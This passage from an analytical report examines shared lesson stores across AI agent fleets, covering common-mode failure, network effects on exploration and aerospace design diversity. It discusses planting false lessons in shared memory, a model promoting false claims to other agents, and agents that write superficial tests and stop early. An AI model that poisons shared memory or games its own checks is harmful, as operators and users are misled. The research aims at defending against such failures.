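The form of the lesson probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the coding experiments, general advice produced the full 3.7-point gain for GPT-5-mini, while complete records of past commands produced a gain of 1.1 points and lowered success on two benchmarks. In one failure, an agent followed the commands from an earlier machine-learning task too literally and got runtime errors because they did not fit the new task. Advice to inspect the scoring rules first, or to test a fix before submitting it, does not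 depend on the details of a particular task. Kim and colleagues found that only 5.5 percent of the benefit from shared lessons came from transferring a particular algorithm.

An operator could therefore keep detailed procedures within each role and share general advice. But general advice can mislead the most agents. Kim and colleagues found cases in which lessons about checking one's work gave agents false confidence. The agents wrote a superficial test, passed it and stopped, having missed part of what the task required. Such advice applies to almost every task, so if an operator shares it across all roles, splitting the rest of the store by role does not protect against it.

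Shared code has a similar weakness. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) let agents save sequences of tool calls as small programs and reuse them. In one example, a program that looked up dog breeds returned a blank for a rare breed, which crashed a second program that relied on it and a third that relied on the second. Allowing saved programs to call one another reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 90 to 79 percent. A fault in a widely used program can spread to several kinds of work even if the lessons for each are kept separate.

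### Splitting by model family

Experience from several models can be better than experience from one. Belikova and colleagues compared skills revised from different models' records of their work. Skills based on several models' records reached 73.1 percent accuracy on test tasks, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 percent for skills based on a single model's records. They pooled the records before the skill was written, so the result supports pooling evidence across model families, which differs somewhat from letting each family add finished lessons to a common store.

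When agents shared finished lessons, those written by the same model were usually the most useful. Kim and colleagues report these average success rates on three coding benchmarks:

| Model reading the lessons | No lessons | Another model's lessons | Its own lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek), 52.8% (Qwen) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT) | 41.3% |

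Models did better with borrowed lessons than with none in every case, though sometimes only slightly. Two of the three models did better with their own lessons than with borrowed ones, by 1 to 2.5 points, but Qwen did not. On these figures, separating the families would hardly reduce performance, provided each family had enough experience of its own.

In *SkillCraft*, by contrast, the quality of the model that wrote a program mattered more than whether the same model used it. Chen and colleagues had four models write reusable programs for eight hard tasks and gave each model's programs to all four. With Claude's programs, every model solved all eight tasks and used 54 to 81 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than it did without saved programs. With MiniMax's programs, the change in token use ranged from an 18 percent decrease to a 48 percent increase. Gemini's programs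 cut Claude's token use by 69 percent but Gemini's own by only 15 percent. With only eight tasks, a model that solves all of them could still have a true success rate of about 70 percent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems should take their skills from the most capable models rather than from every participant. This is sensible for average performance, but it raises the risk of common-mode failure because agents from every family would be exposed to the same model's mistakes.

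### Two models exchange their stores

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, exchanged complete stores between two models. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted 97 simulated banking requests four times, starting with an empty store. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and saved a rule from it. The researchers then froze both stores and gave each model the other's. These are the success rates over all four attempts:

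| Model | No memory | Its own growing store | The other model's frozen store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Both models gained from borrowed lessons, even though one was much stronger than the other. The comparison between the last two columns slightly favours the borrowed stores because they were complete from the first attempt. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and each figure comes from a single run.

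The clearest test of transfer uses tasks that one model never solved without memory but the other solved while building its store. There were 49 such tasks for Mistral and 7 for Sonnet. Mistral succeeded in 31 percent of attempts on them with Sonnet's store, and Sonnet succeeded in 32 percent with Mistral's. The similarity means little because Sonnet's rate, based on only seven tasks, has an uncertainty range of 5 to 63 percent.

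The evidence that borrowed lessons did harm is slight. With Mistral's store, Sonnet never solved 8 of the 40 tasks it had solved at least once without memory. It had solved 6 of those 8 only once in four attempts, so luck could account for most of the loss.

Tablan and colleagues do not report how often the two models failed together, but this can be counted from the outcomes they publish for every attempt. The table gives the number of joint failures out of 97 tasks, counted in two ways. Counting only the fourth attempt is fairer to the growing stores, which by then held lessons from three rounds.

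| Lessons the two models read | Neither model solved it in four attempts | Expected if independent | Both models failed the fourth attempt | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 49 | 72 | 68 |
| Each its own store | 29 | 23 | 42 | 37 |
| Both the Sonnet-built store | 26 | 17 | 37 | 33 |
| Both the Mistral-built store | 43 | 34 | 57 | 48 |

When both models used lessons from Sonnet, the stronger model, they had slightly fewer joint failures than when each used its own store. When both used Mistral's lessons, they had many more. This was mostly because Sonnet's lessons were more useful to both models. Mistral left 65 tasks unsolved with its own lessons and 46 with Sonnet's, while Sonnet left 35 unsolved with its own and 51 with Mistral's.

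It is less clear whether sharing also made the failures more dependent. With the Sonnet-built store, joint failures across four attempts exceeded the number expected if failures were independent by about 9 tasks, compared with 6 for separate stores. On the fourth attempt alone, the excess was 4 tasks, compared with 5 for separate stores. With the Mistral-built store, the excess was larger than with separate stores on both measures. Differences of a few tasks in single runs could easily be chance, and the arrangements were not strictly comparable because a model with its own store kept receiving corrections for its own mistakes.

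These counts are also weak evidence about false lessons, because every correction in the experiment was right. A wrong correction would be hard to undo, because under the system's instructions agents must never contradict, weaken or add exceptions to a rule marked as verified, and must record any conflicting experience in a separate note. With perfect feedback, this protects good rules from careless edits. In a real bank, a supervisor's mistaken correction would be protected too, and with a shared store it would reach both models.

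### Shared errors or lost lessons

When several model families share a lesson store, one family's mistake can mislead the others, as happened when Yu and colleagues had Qwen promote false claims to agents running other models. But with separate stores, a family may keep failing at tasks that another has already learned to do. Reading Sonnet's rules, for example, greatly improved Mistral's performance. Pooling can also help agents search for solutions that none has yet found.

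Average success rates aren't enough to choose between separate stores and a common one, because they don't measure how often model families fail together. Suppose two families each fail on 10 percent of cases with separate stores and on 8 percent with a common one, and that they fail together on 2 percent of cases with separate stores and on 6 percent with the common one. The common store makes each family more reliable, but it triples the chance that an agent from one family and a reviewer from the other will both be wrong. As in the arithmetic of partitions, the better choice depends on how the operator uses the agents.

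None of these six studies reports how often agents fail together with shared stores and with split ones. Nearly all their results are averages, though two studies also measure reliability. Tablan and colleagues report how often a model solved a task in all four attempts. This figure rose from 3.1 percent without memory to 9.3 percent with the borrowed store for Mistral, and from 11.5 to 16.5 percent for Sonnet. On one benchmark, Hu and colleagues report how often an agent succeeded in all three attempts. Sharing raised this figure for three models and lowered it slightly for a fourth, whereas average success rose for all four. Both studies measure the consistency of a single agent, not whether different agents fail on the same case.

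### An experiment that would measure joint failure

A suitable experiment would vary the models and the stores separately. The smallest useful version has four agents, two model families of similar ability and five arrangements:

| Model families | Stores |
|---|---|
| One | One store for all four agents |
| One | Two stores, with agents assigned at random |
| Two | One store for all four agents |
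| Two | Two stores, each with one agent from each family |
| Two | Two stores, one for each family |

Comparing one store with two in a single-family fleet isolates the effect of splitting. Comparing the last two rows, which both have two families and two stores, shows whether it matters that the split follows family lines. All five fleets should work through the same total number of tasks, because splitting a store does not give an operator extra cases to learn from.

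Researchers would need to plant false lessons in more than one way. In some runs, they would give a false document to a single agent, and partitioning should keep the error from spreading beyond that agent's partition. In others, they would give the document to agents in every partition, and partitioning should help much less. A third set of runs would have no planted falsehoods, to show what the agents get wrong on their own.

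At intervals, the researchers would freeze the stores and give all four agents the same new cases. They would repeat each case several times to distinguish cases an agent reliably gets wrong from those it failed by chance. They would record which agents failed on which cases and report the average failure rate, the rate at which agents from different partitions failed on the same case, and the share of cases on which all four failed. They should also record how long each false lesson survived.

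Experiments have to repeat the whole run, including the learning, because a thousand test cases on one store still sample only one history of what that store learned. If a shared store acquires a serious false lesson in 10 percent of runs, there is a 12 percent chance that none of 20 runs will include one. With 100 runs of each arrangement, a 10 percent risk would produce about ten bad runs and a 1 percent risk about one, which is enough to tell them apart.

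Much of the equipment for such an experiment exists. Tablan and colleagues have released their software and data, and the admission benchmark of Li and colleagues supplies invented facts whose truth is known. The obstacle is probably the number of simulated conversations. With 97 tasks and four attempts at each, 100 runs of all five arrangements would take about 776,000, about 330 times as many as the store exchange and its comparison runs required. Planting a false lesson in every run would avoid the wait for a rare event, so ten runs per arrangement might be enough to detect a large effect. That would take about 78,000 conversations.

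## Experiments on connected groups and the loss of exploration

Sharing lessons can cause a second problem even when every lesson is true. Agents that read the same lessons tend to try the same things, so a fleet that shares its first workable method may never look for a better one. Researchers who study groups call this a trade-off between exploration (searching for new solutions) and exploitation (using the best solution found so far). They have mostly tested it by varying who can see whose results. Their findings conflict, and much of the conflict comes from differences in how group members copy.

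### How copying can end a search

The best-known model comes from *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, an early version of a paper Lazer and Friedman published in 2007. Each solution in their simulation is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on five of the others. The possible solutions can be pictured as a landscape in which height represents payoff. Because the choices affect one another, the landscape is rugged, with many peaks from which any single change leads downhill. Most of these peaks are far lower than the highest.

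A hundred agents start from random solutions and repeat two steps:

1. Each agent looks at the solutions of its neighbours in the network. If the best of them beats its own, the agent copies it in full.
2. If no neighbour is doing better, the agent changes one of its own choices at random and keeps the change only if the payoff rises.

A landscape with two choices shows how a fully connected group can miss the best solution. Suppose doing both things the old way scores 6, changing either one alone scores 4, and changing both scores 10. An agent that does both the old way is stuck, because either single change lowers its score. An agent that has already changed one thing scores only 4, but it is one change away from 10. In a fully connected network, it sees a neighbour scoring 6, copies that neighbour and gets stuck too. In a sparse network, it may not learn about the 6 for several rounds,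 which gives it time to try the second change. Once it reaches 10, the solution spreads to everyone.

Well-connected groups did better at first and worse in the long run. Making agents compare solutions more often had the same effect as adding links between them. The long-run disadvantage depends on the problem having several local optima, because a group that keeps improving its solutions will reach a single optimum however its members communicate.

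In the simulation study *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) found that on a rugged landscape, 16 agents who only copied each other ended with a worse best solution than 16 who worked alone. Copying still raised the average quality of the agents' solutions, because everyone soon matched the best member.

### Giving up on a good idea too early

Sparse contact can also stop a group from abandoning a good idea after a run of bad luck. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from their own results and their neighbours'. If everyone sees the same discouraging results and drops the new method, it produces no more data that could correct the mistake. In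 Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw all the results settled on a method faster than groups arranged in a ring, but they chose the worse method more often.

Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped the idea after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and it took about thirty years to regain support.

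Suppose an old treatment cures 50 percent of patients and a new one cures 55 percent. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients and will drop it if fewer than half recover. If they pool their results, there is a 13 percent chance that fewer than half of the hundred patients recover and all ten doctors drop the treatment. If each doctor looks only at their own patients, each has a 26 percent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do so is less than 2 in a million. The doctors who continue keep producing evidence, which can lead the others to resume the treatment when they share results.

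If each doctor treats a hundred patients instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results are misleading falls below 0.1 percent, leaving almost no risk for isolation to reduce. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, who rechecked Zollman's model, likewise reported in 2017 that sparse networks have an advantage only when learning is hard, that is, when groups are small, each scientist gathers little data and the two methods are nearly equal. Otherwise, limiting contact mainly slows the group down.

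For a fleet, this suggests immediately pooling what agents learn about common cases, where thousands of results soon average out bad luck. Isolating agents at first is more likely to help with rare cases, where a promising approach could fail its first few trials and disappear from the store.

Zollman also found that stubbornness can replace isolation, because scientists with strong initial opinions kept both methods in use even in a well-connected group. Combining stubbornness with sparse contact worked badly, because the group then often failed to settle on one method.

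Sharing can also reduce exploration because people leave the experimenting to others. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), in *Experimentation in Networks*, model agents who think ahead and know they will learn from their neighbours' successes. The denser the network, the less they experiment and the less information the group produces in total. The agents are best off at an intermediate density, which balances making discoveries against spreading them. Unlike the agents in this model, a fleet's operator can remedy the problem by assigning some agents to experiment.

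### Why well-connected people did better

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the theory on people in 2012 and got the opposite result. Groups of 16 played an online game in which they searched a hidden map for oil. In each of 15 rounds, every player picked a spot, learned how much it earned and saw what three neighbours had picked and earned. Each player had three neighbours in all eight networks tested, but the average number of steps between players ranged from 2.20 in the best-connected network to 3.87 in the worst. Groups in the better-connected networks earned more, even though the maps were rugged.

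He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reanalysed 232 of these games in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*. Average payoff fell by 4.65 points for each additional step between players, or about 8 points from the best-connected network to the worst. The trend is clear when each game counts as one observation, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance when each of the eight networks does, so the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 232 games.

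One explanation is that people do not copy in the way Lazer and Friedman's agents do. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) ran the same kind of simulation with two copying rules. Each agent looked at three others and considered the solution with the highest payoff under one rule, or the most common solution under the other. Under both rules, it switched only if the new solution beat its own, and otherwise it searched by itself, one change at a time. Barkoczi and Galesic averaged 1,000 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of rule, network and landscape.

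Sparse networks did better when agents copied the best performer, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but dense networks did better when agents copied the most common solution, as in the experiment with people. Copying the most common solution also gave better long-run results in every network. The most common solution among three others is often no better than the one an agent already has, so the agent keeps searching, and good solutions still spread once a few agents hold them. Mason and Watts's players seem to have copied this way, since they were disproportionately likely to adopt a solution that two or three neighbours shared, but their exact rules are unknown.

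If this explanation is right, people who are made to copy the best performer should do better in sparse networks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) tested this with 180 data scientists. Participants chose which variables to include in a statistical model. One example was predicting a company's weekly sales from any subset of 14 variables, which gives 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy somebody else's whole model. If a change made the model worse, the software restored the earlier version.

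Each of the eight trials used a different problem and two groups that started from identical positions. In the dense group everyone was connected to everyone, while in the sparse group each person saw only four neighbours. After the first round, the average solution was 69 percent better in the dense groups. By the end, the sparse group was ahead in all eight trials on both its best and its average solution. Sparse groups found the best possible solution in four trials, and dense groups never did. Both kinds of group spent the same share of rounds exploring, but members of the sparse groups were more spread out, so their attempts covered a wider range of solutions.

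The difference in contact was modest. Seven of the eight trials used groups of ten, in which no two members of the sparse group were more than three steps apart. To keep the amount of information equal, the software showed members of the dense groups only the four best solutions in the group, whereas members of the sparse groups saw their four neighbours' solutions, good or bad. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of more contact and seeing only the best solutions, and it made people search in the way that Lazer and Friedman assumed. It is strong evidence that their mechanism works under these conditions, but not that people ordinarily search this way.

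Lesson stores can resemble either copying rule. A store that ranks lessons by past success and retrieves the top few is close to a leaderboard. One that requires several agents to support a lesson is closer to following the most common solution, with the added risk that the agents may only be repeating one another. Unlike the simulated agents, an agent reading a lesson usually cannot check exactly whether a solution is better before adopting it.

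### Partial and occasional contact

Partly connected groups do better on some problems than isolated or fully connected ones. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) had groups of people combine ingredients into remedies in a computer game. Players could improve the remedies along separate lines, and the most advanced remedies required combining products from different lines. In fully connected groups, everyone soon copied the most successful player, so the group pursued one line and neglected the others. Partly connected groups of the same size kept more lines going, and some produced complex remedies that no fully connected group found. Complete isolation would not have worked either, because someone has to combine products from the different lines.

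Groups can also vary when members communicate, rather than with whom. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. In some groups, members never saw each other's answers. In others, they saw them every round or only at intervals. Groups without contact often found the best route, but their average answers were poor. Constant contact improved the average answer but made groups less likely to find the best route. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as groups without contact, and their average answer was about as good as with constant contact.

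In the same experiment, when the software stored each person's best answer so that they could reload and modify it, average performance rose and exploration fell, much as with constant contact. An agent's private memory store may therefore discourage exploration even if no other agent can read it, and splitting a store among agents would not prevent this.

Akçakır and colleagues simulated a kind of contact that broadens the search. Each agent's particular skill lets it see a few possible moves that others can't. An agent can copy a neighbour's solution or collaborate by asking what the neighbour would try in its place. A sparse network did better when agents mostly copied, while a fully connected one did better when they mostly collaborated. The best results came from collaborating first and copying later. In runs of ten rounds, one round of collaboration before any copying was enough to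 put the fully connected network ahead.

A fleet could imitate this schedule by sharing suggestions early and holding back finished methods until the search has slowed. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of this research, cites a similar finding that networks which become denser over time can outperform any fixed network. Both approaches assume that someone can tell when to stop searching, which is easy to arrange in a simulation of ten rounds but harder in a customer-service fleet that never finishes its task.

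### Language models on the same eight networks

In July 2026, He and colleagues repeated the Mason-Watts game with language models. Each of the 16 players was a separate instance of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers ran 480 games, using the original eight networks and 60 new maps at three levels of difficulty.

In 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, the agents picked the exact centre of the map. This is a sensible first guess for one agent, but 16 agents who all make it learn no more than one would. In a second version of the experiment, He and colleagues added one sentence to the first-round prompt telling each agent to choose its first spot at random.

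They also ran two programs that build a statistical estimate of the map from the results so far and use it to choose the next spot. The programs saw the same information as the language models. The results were as follows:

| Players | Change in average payoff per extra step between players | Games in which the group found the highest peak | Choices close to a neighbour's last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
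| Language models, original prompt | −0.41 (may be chance) | 25–54% | 77% |
| Language models, random start | −1.37 | 62–76% | 86% |
| Statistical search programs | −0.99 and −1.26 | 91–99% | 74–75% |
| People, on different maps | −4.65 | Not comparable | 54% |

Being well connected helped the language models only when they started from random places. Even then, the network mattered much less than the prompt. The sentence added to the prompt raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. By the last round, the network made no detectable difference because the agents had all gathered in one area.

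The agents lost their variety much faster than people did. By round 15, two randomly chosen players were about 10 squares apart in the human groups and only 2 or 3 in the groups of language models. The copying rates in the last column probably exaggerate the difference, because an agent counted as copying whenever it chose a spot within three squares of a neighbour's previous one, even if it was only returning to its own best spot. Once a group has gathered on one peak, nearly every choice counts as copying. Players who copied more tended to earn more, and this correlation is more informative than the copying rates. It was 0.69 among people, 0.25 among language models with the original prompt, 0.42 among language models with the random start, and about 0.9 among the statistical programs.

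The experiment used a single model and a single prompt template, and searching a map is much simpler than writing software or handling complaints. Another model might not start in the centre. But the problem is likely to recur, because identical copies of a model tend to make the same first guess whether or not they communicate. Giving each agent its own lesson store would not have helped in the first round, because no agent had learned anything yet. The variety had to come from the instructions, though an operator might also get some by using different models.

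Two studies of how language models reach agreement give a mixed picture of sparse networks. In both, pairs of agents earn points by choosing the same arbitrary word or letter, so the studies measure agreement rather than the quality of a solution. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) used the eight Mason-Watts networks and found that those with longer paths preserved more competing conventions. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents with behaviour extracted from four models. The sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long to agree as fully connected ones.

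Passaro and colleagues also planted agents that always pushed a rival convention. For most models, the networked groups were easier to overturn than fully connected ones, even though they had been slower to agree. On the most uneven network, the planted agents had to make up 16 percent of the population if placed at random, but only 3 percent if they held the best-connected positions. Removing links can therefore preserve variety while still leaving a few agents with a great deal of influence.

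### Agents that share experience as they rewrite themselves

*Group-Evolving Agents*, by Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), seems at first to show that sharing works better than isolation. The agents improve by rewriting their own harness. In the baseline, an older method, one agent at a time produces a modified copy of itself, and separate lines of descent exchange nothing. In the new method, two agents at a time read each other's records, including past code changes and failed tasks, and each then produces a modified copy of itself.

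After both methods had produced 60 agents, the best agent from the sharing method solved 71.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 56.7 percent for the best agent from isolated lines. On Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter tasks in several programming languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 percent. Weng and colleagues traced nine useful tools that agents had invented. The best sharing agent had eight of them, and the best isolated agent had five. The four it lacked existed elsewhere in the isolated population.

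The size of the first gap is uncertain. The 56.7 percent score matches no whole number of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, but it does match 34 out of 60, and 60 is the number of tasks in the two preliminary tests that each agent had to pass before facing the full benchmark. The 71.0 percent score matches 355 out of 500 and no number out of 60. The headline comparison therefore appears to compare a score on the full benchmark with one on a small part of it. A score of 34 out of 60 is compatible with a true success rate of about 44 to 68 percent, so the sharing method probably did better. The Polyglot scores correspond to 53 and 41 out of 60.

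Besides sharing, the new method differs from the baseline in how it chooses its pair of parents. It multiplies each agent's success rate by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks the agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most like it. For example, an agent that solves 60 percent of tasks with a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one that solves 50 percent with a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15, so the weaker but more unusual agent ranks higher. This selection rule deliberately protects variety. Because the comparison changes both sharing and selection at once, it can't separate their effects.

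The groups were also small, with only two agents sharing experience in any round while the rest of the archive went unused. This is closer to Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups than to a fleet in which a thousand agents read one store, so we can infer little from the result about what would have happened if all 60 agents had pooled everything from the start.

In a separate test, Weng and colleagues planted a bug in one agent's code. The agent repaired it in an average of 1.4 rounds when it could read the records of a sound partner, compared with 5 when it worked alone. They ran only five trials of each kind, but the direction of the difference makes sense. The faster repair depended on a partner without the same bug, which a fleet lacks after a common-mode failure.

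### Better lessons and separate failures

Hemmatian and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that dense networks suit easy problems and sparse networks suit hard problems with many local peaks. The evidence is uneven. Mason and Watts found an advantage for dense networks on rugged maps, and He and colleagues found no sign that harder maps favoured sparse networks. Ruggedness seems necessary for sharing to do this kind of harm, but it isn't sufficient. Agents must also copy the best solution in full and begin with enough variety to lose.

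How densely a fleet should be connected also depends on how long its lessons stay useful. Densely connected groups were ahead early on in both Lazer and Friedman's simulation and Brackbill and Centola's trials. If a company changes its product every month, a method found quickly may be more useful than a better one found just before it becomes obsolete. A fleet that will do the same kind of work for years has more reason to search slowly.

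None of these studies measured common-mode failure. In the search experiments, every solution was exactly as good as it appeared, so copying could make a group miss a better solution but never led it to adopt one with a hidden fault. A service fleet can miss a better solution in the same way, by settling on a method that resolves 70 percent of complaints when another would resolve 80. Its failures may be scattered evenly across agents and days, so there is no sudden disaster and the loss may go unnoticed.

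The two benefits also call for separation at different times. To keep exploring, agents should work apart while they search and then share what they find. To avoid failing together, they must still differ after the search has ended, while they are using their lessons. But by the end of the trial that Brackbill and Centola describe in most detail, nearly every member of the sparse group was using the same solution.

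Suppose ten groups of agents search separately, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding a method that cuts its failure rate from 30 to 10 percent. The chance that at least one group finds it is 89 percent. If the operator gives the method to all ten groups, the whole fleet improves. But if the method has a flaw that appears only when a supplier changes its prices, all ten groups will fail on the same day. If the groups had never shared, an average of two would have been using the method, and the other eight would have kept failing 30 percent of the time. An operator can compromise by leaving one or two groups on a different method after the rest switch, and accepting more ordinary failures from those groups.

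## The record of diverse and identical systems in service

Leaving part of a fleet on a different method is an old idea in aerospace. Some vehicles carry a second control system of a different design in case the first has a design fault, while others carry only identical copies of one system.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to two identical units that failed within a tenth of a second of each other.

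The units were inertial reference systems, which calculate a rocket's orientation and speed from gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was active and the other stood by to take over, and both ran the same software. The failure went as follows:

1. The software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large and the conversion failed.
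2. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, and the standby unit did so.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read the data as flight measurements. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

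Shutting down a unit with a random hardware fault is sensible because the spare is probably still working. Lions describes a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. As a result, a software error shut down two units whose hardware was working.

The calculation that failed was meant to align the unit before lift-off and wasn't needed in flight. On the earlier Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could resume an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, which pushed the number past its limit. A shared lesson can fail in the same way when agents apply it to a product or customer unlike the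 one they learned it from.

It is unclear whether a separately written second program would have saved the rocket. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload, after reasoning that those three values could not grow too large. A second team might have protected all seven, but it would presumably have worked from the same specification, which left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required a shutdown after any error. The aviation software standard DO-178C warns, in a passage that NASA (2022) quotes, that work completed before the versions diverge remains a potential source of error.

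The Ariane 5 inquiry board recommended that engineers switch off the alignment function at lift-off, keep sensors sending their best estimates, test the real equipment with realistic flight data, and make backup plans that allow for software failures. It did not recommend writing a second version of the software. A ground test of a single unit, using a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, would have exposed the fault.

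Other systems with a standby have failed in similar ways. In a review of common-mode software failures, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp list Ariane 5 alongside an outage at NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider, which had a second flight server ready to take over from the first.

### Two kinds of computer in Airbus aircraft

Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has used different kinds of computer to fly the same aircraft. In these fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into electrical commands to the control surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how the computers' designs differ and what they share.

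Each aircraft has primary and secondary flight computers. On the A380, the two types have different processors, different functional specifications and different tools for generating code. The secondary computers also do less. For example, they lack some of the functions that keep the aircraft within safe limits, and Traverse and colleagues consider their simpler software more robust. On the A340-600, any one of four computers is enough to control pitch.

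Each computer contains a second level of diversity. One channel issues commands and another monitors it. The two channels use hardware of basically the same design but run different software. If their results diverge significantly, the computer disconnects itself and another computer takes over.

The channels can't require exact agreement, because separately written programs often produce slightly different answers that are both acceptable. Airbus therefore tolerates small differences. This works for a continuous quantity such as the angle of a control surface, but Bishop points out that it doesn't work for a choice between incompatible actions. For example, two railway programs might prevent a collision in different ways, one by stopping train A and the other by stopping train B. Either plan is safe, but the programs must follow the same one, and voting on each signal separately may not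 produce a consistent plan. Designers can add points where the programs must agree before continuing, but these determine part of each program's structure and may make the programs more alike.

Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which having a second type of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons stopped working. They came from a batch with a component that didn't fully meet the specified temperature range. On an A340, a peculiar failure of one hardware component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers. Traverse and colleagues conclude that experience has fully justified the second type of computer. Both incidents were common-mode failures of computers of the same type, but they began in hardware, so neither is an example of separately written software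 compensating for a software fault.

Airbus also found that keeping design teams apart no longer guaranteed different hardware. As the number of electronics suppliers fell, two teams choosing components independently became more likely to choose some of the same ones. The teams now agree in advance to pick different components, which is forced diversity. Two departments that choose AI models independently could have the same problem, because there are few leading developers.

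The Airbus flight computers still have some things in common. Engineers specify all their functions in one graphical language, and the computers rely on shared sensors for airspeed and motion. Traverse and colleagues credit a strict development process for much of the system's safety and describe the use of different computers as an additional protection.

### One program for the Boeing 777

Boeing originally planned more software diversity for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, than it ended up using. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), three teams at the supplier GEC-Avionics started writing separate programs for the three primary flight computers. The teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification, which slowed the work, and Boeing eventually had one team write a single program for all three computers. The newspaper attributes this account to an unnamed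 source close to the supplier, and Boeing declined to be interviewed.

The account is plausible because separate teams can generate a lot of correspondence. Bishop reports that each team in NASA's sensor experiment asked an average of 150 questions.

The finished aircraft has three primary flight computers, each with three computing channels, called lanes. In *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a Boeing engineer explains that spares deal with components that stop working, while comparison deals with components that keep working but give wrong results. The lanes check one another, and the three computers use the middle of their three commands. If the commands are for 3, 4 and 12 degrees of movement, the computers send the command for 4.

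Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, but other accounts describe differences in hardware. Palin wrote in an online discussion, from a GEC-Marconi address, that engineers had used three different compilers to translate the same software for three different processors. Boeing's Y. C. Yeh also described dissimilar processors. This arrangement protects against a fault in one processor or compiler, but an error in the program itself can cause all nine lanes to make the same mistake.

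Boeing provided a simpler way to fly the aircraft in that situation. The pilot can switch off the primary flight computers and send commands directly to four mainly analogue control units. Mechanical cables also connect the cockpit to two spoiler panels on the wings and to the adjustable horizontal tail. Boeing therefore put the diversity in a fallback that does a simpler job, rather than in three versions of one complicated program.

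The computers were also vulnerable to a fault in their sensors. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up unexpectedly after leaving Perth because its main motion-sensing unit had supplied false acceleration data. The unit's software had used readings from an accelerometer it had already identified as faulty. This error had been in the software from the start, and neither testing nor certification had revealed it. More versions of the flight-control program would not have removed the fault, because they would all have received the same false data.

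Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment* reports that a separate backup sensor unit limited the upset caused by the software fault, because the flight computers included its readings when selecting the middle value. Airlines had been allowed to fly with the backup unit out of order, but Boeing advised them on 9 August to stop doing so.

### The Space Shuttle's backup software

The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch and re-entry, four ran the same primary software, which IBM wrote. They received the same data and compared their outputs, so they could outvote a broken computer but not an error in the program they shared. The fifth ran a smaller backup program that Rockwell wrote separately. If the primary software failed, the crew could press a button to switch control to the backup.

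No crew had to use the backup software in flight during the Shuttle's 135 missions. This is a good record for the primary software, but it provides no evidence of how well the backup would have performed in an emergency.

The backup did delay the first launch. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, the fifth computer failed to synchronise with the other four. John Garman, who helped manage the software at NASA, published an explanation later that year. To be ready to take over, the backup had to follow the data that the primary computers were exchanging, and it needed each item to arrive at a particular time. A mistake in the primary software's start-up routine created about a 1 in 67 chance that some of the software's work would be out of step with the rest. This happened when engineers started the computers for the launch, and the backup rejected the data that arrived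 at the wrong time. Restarting the primary computers corrected the timing, and the Shuttle launched two days later.

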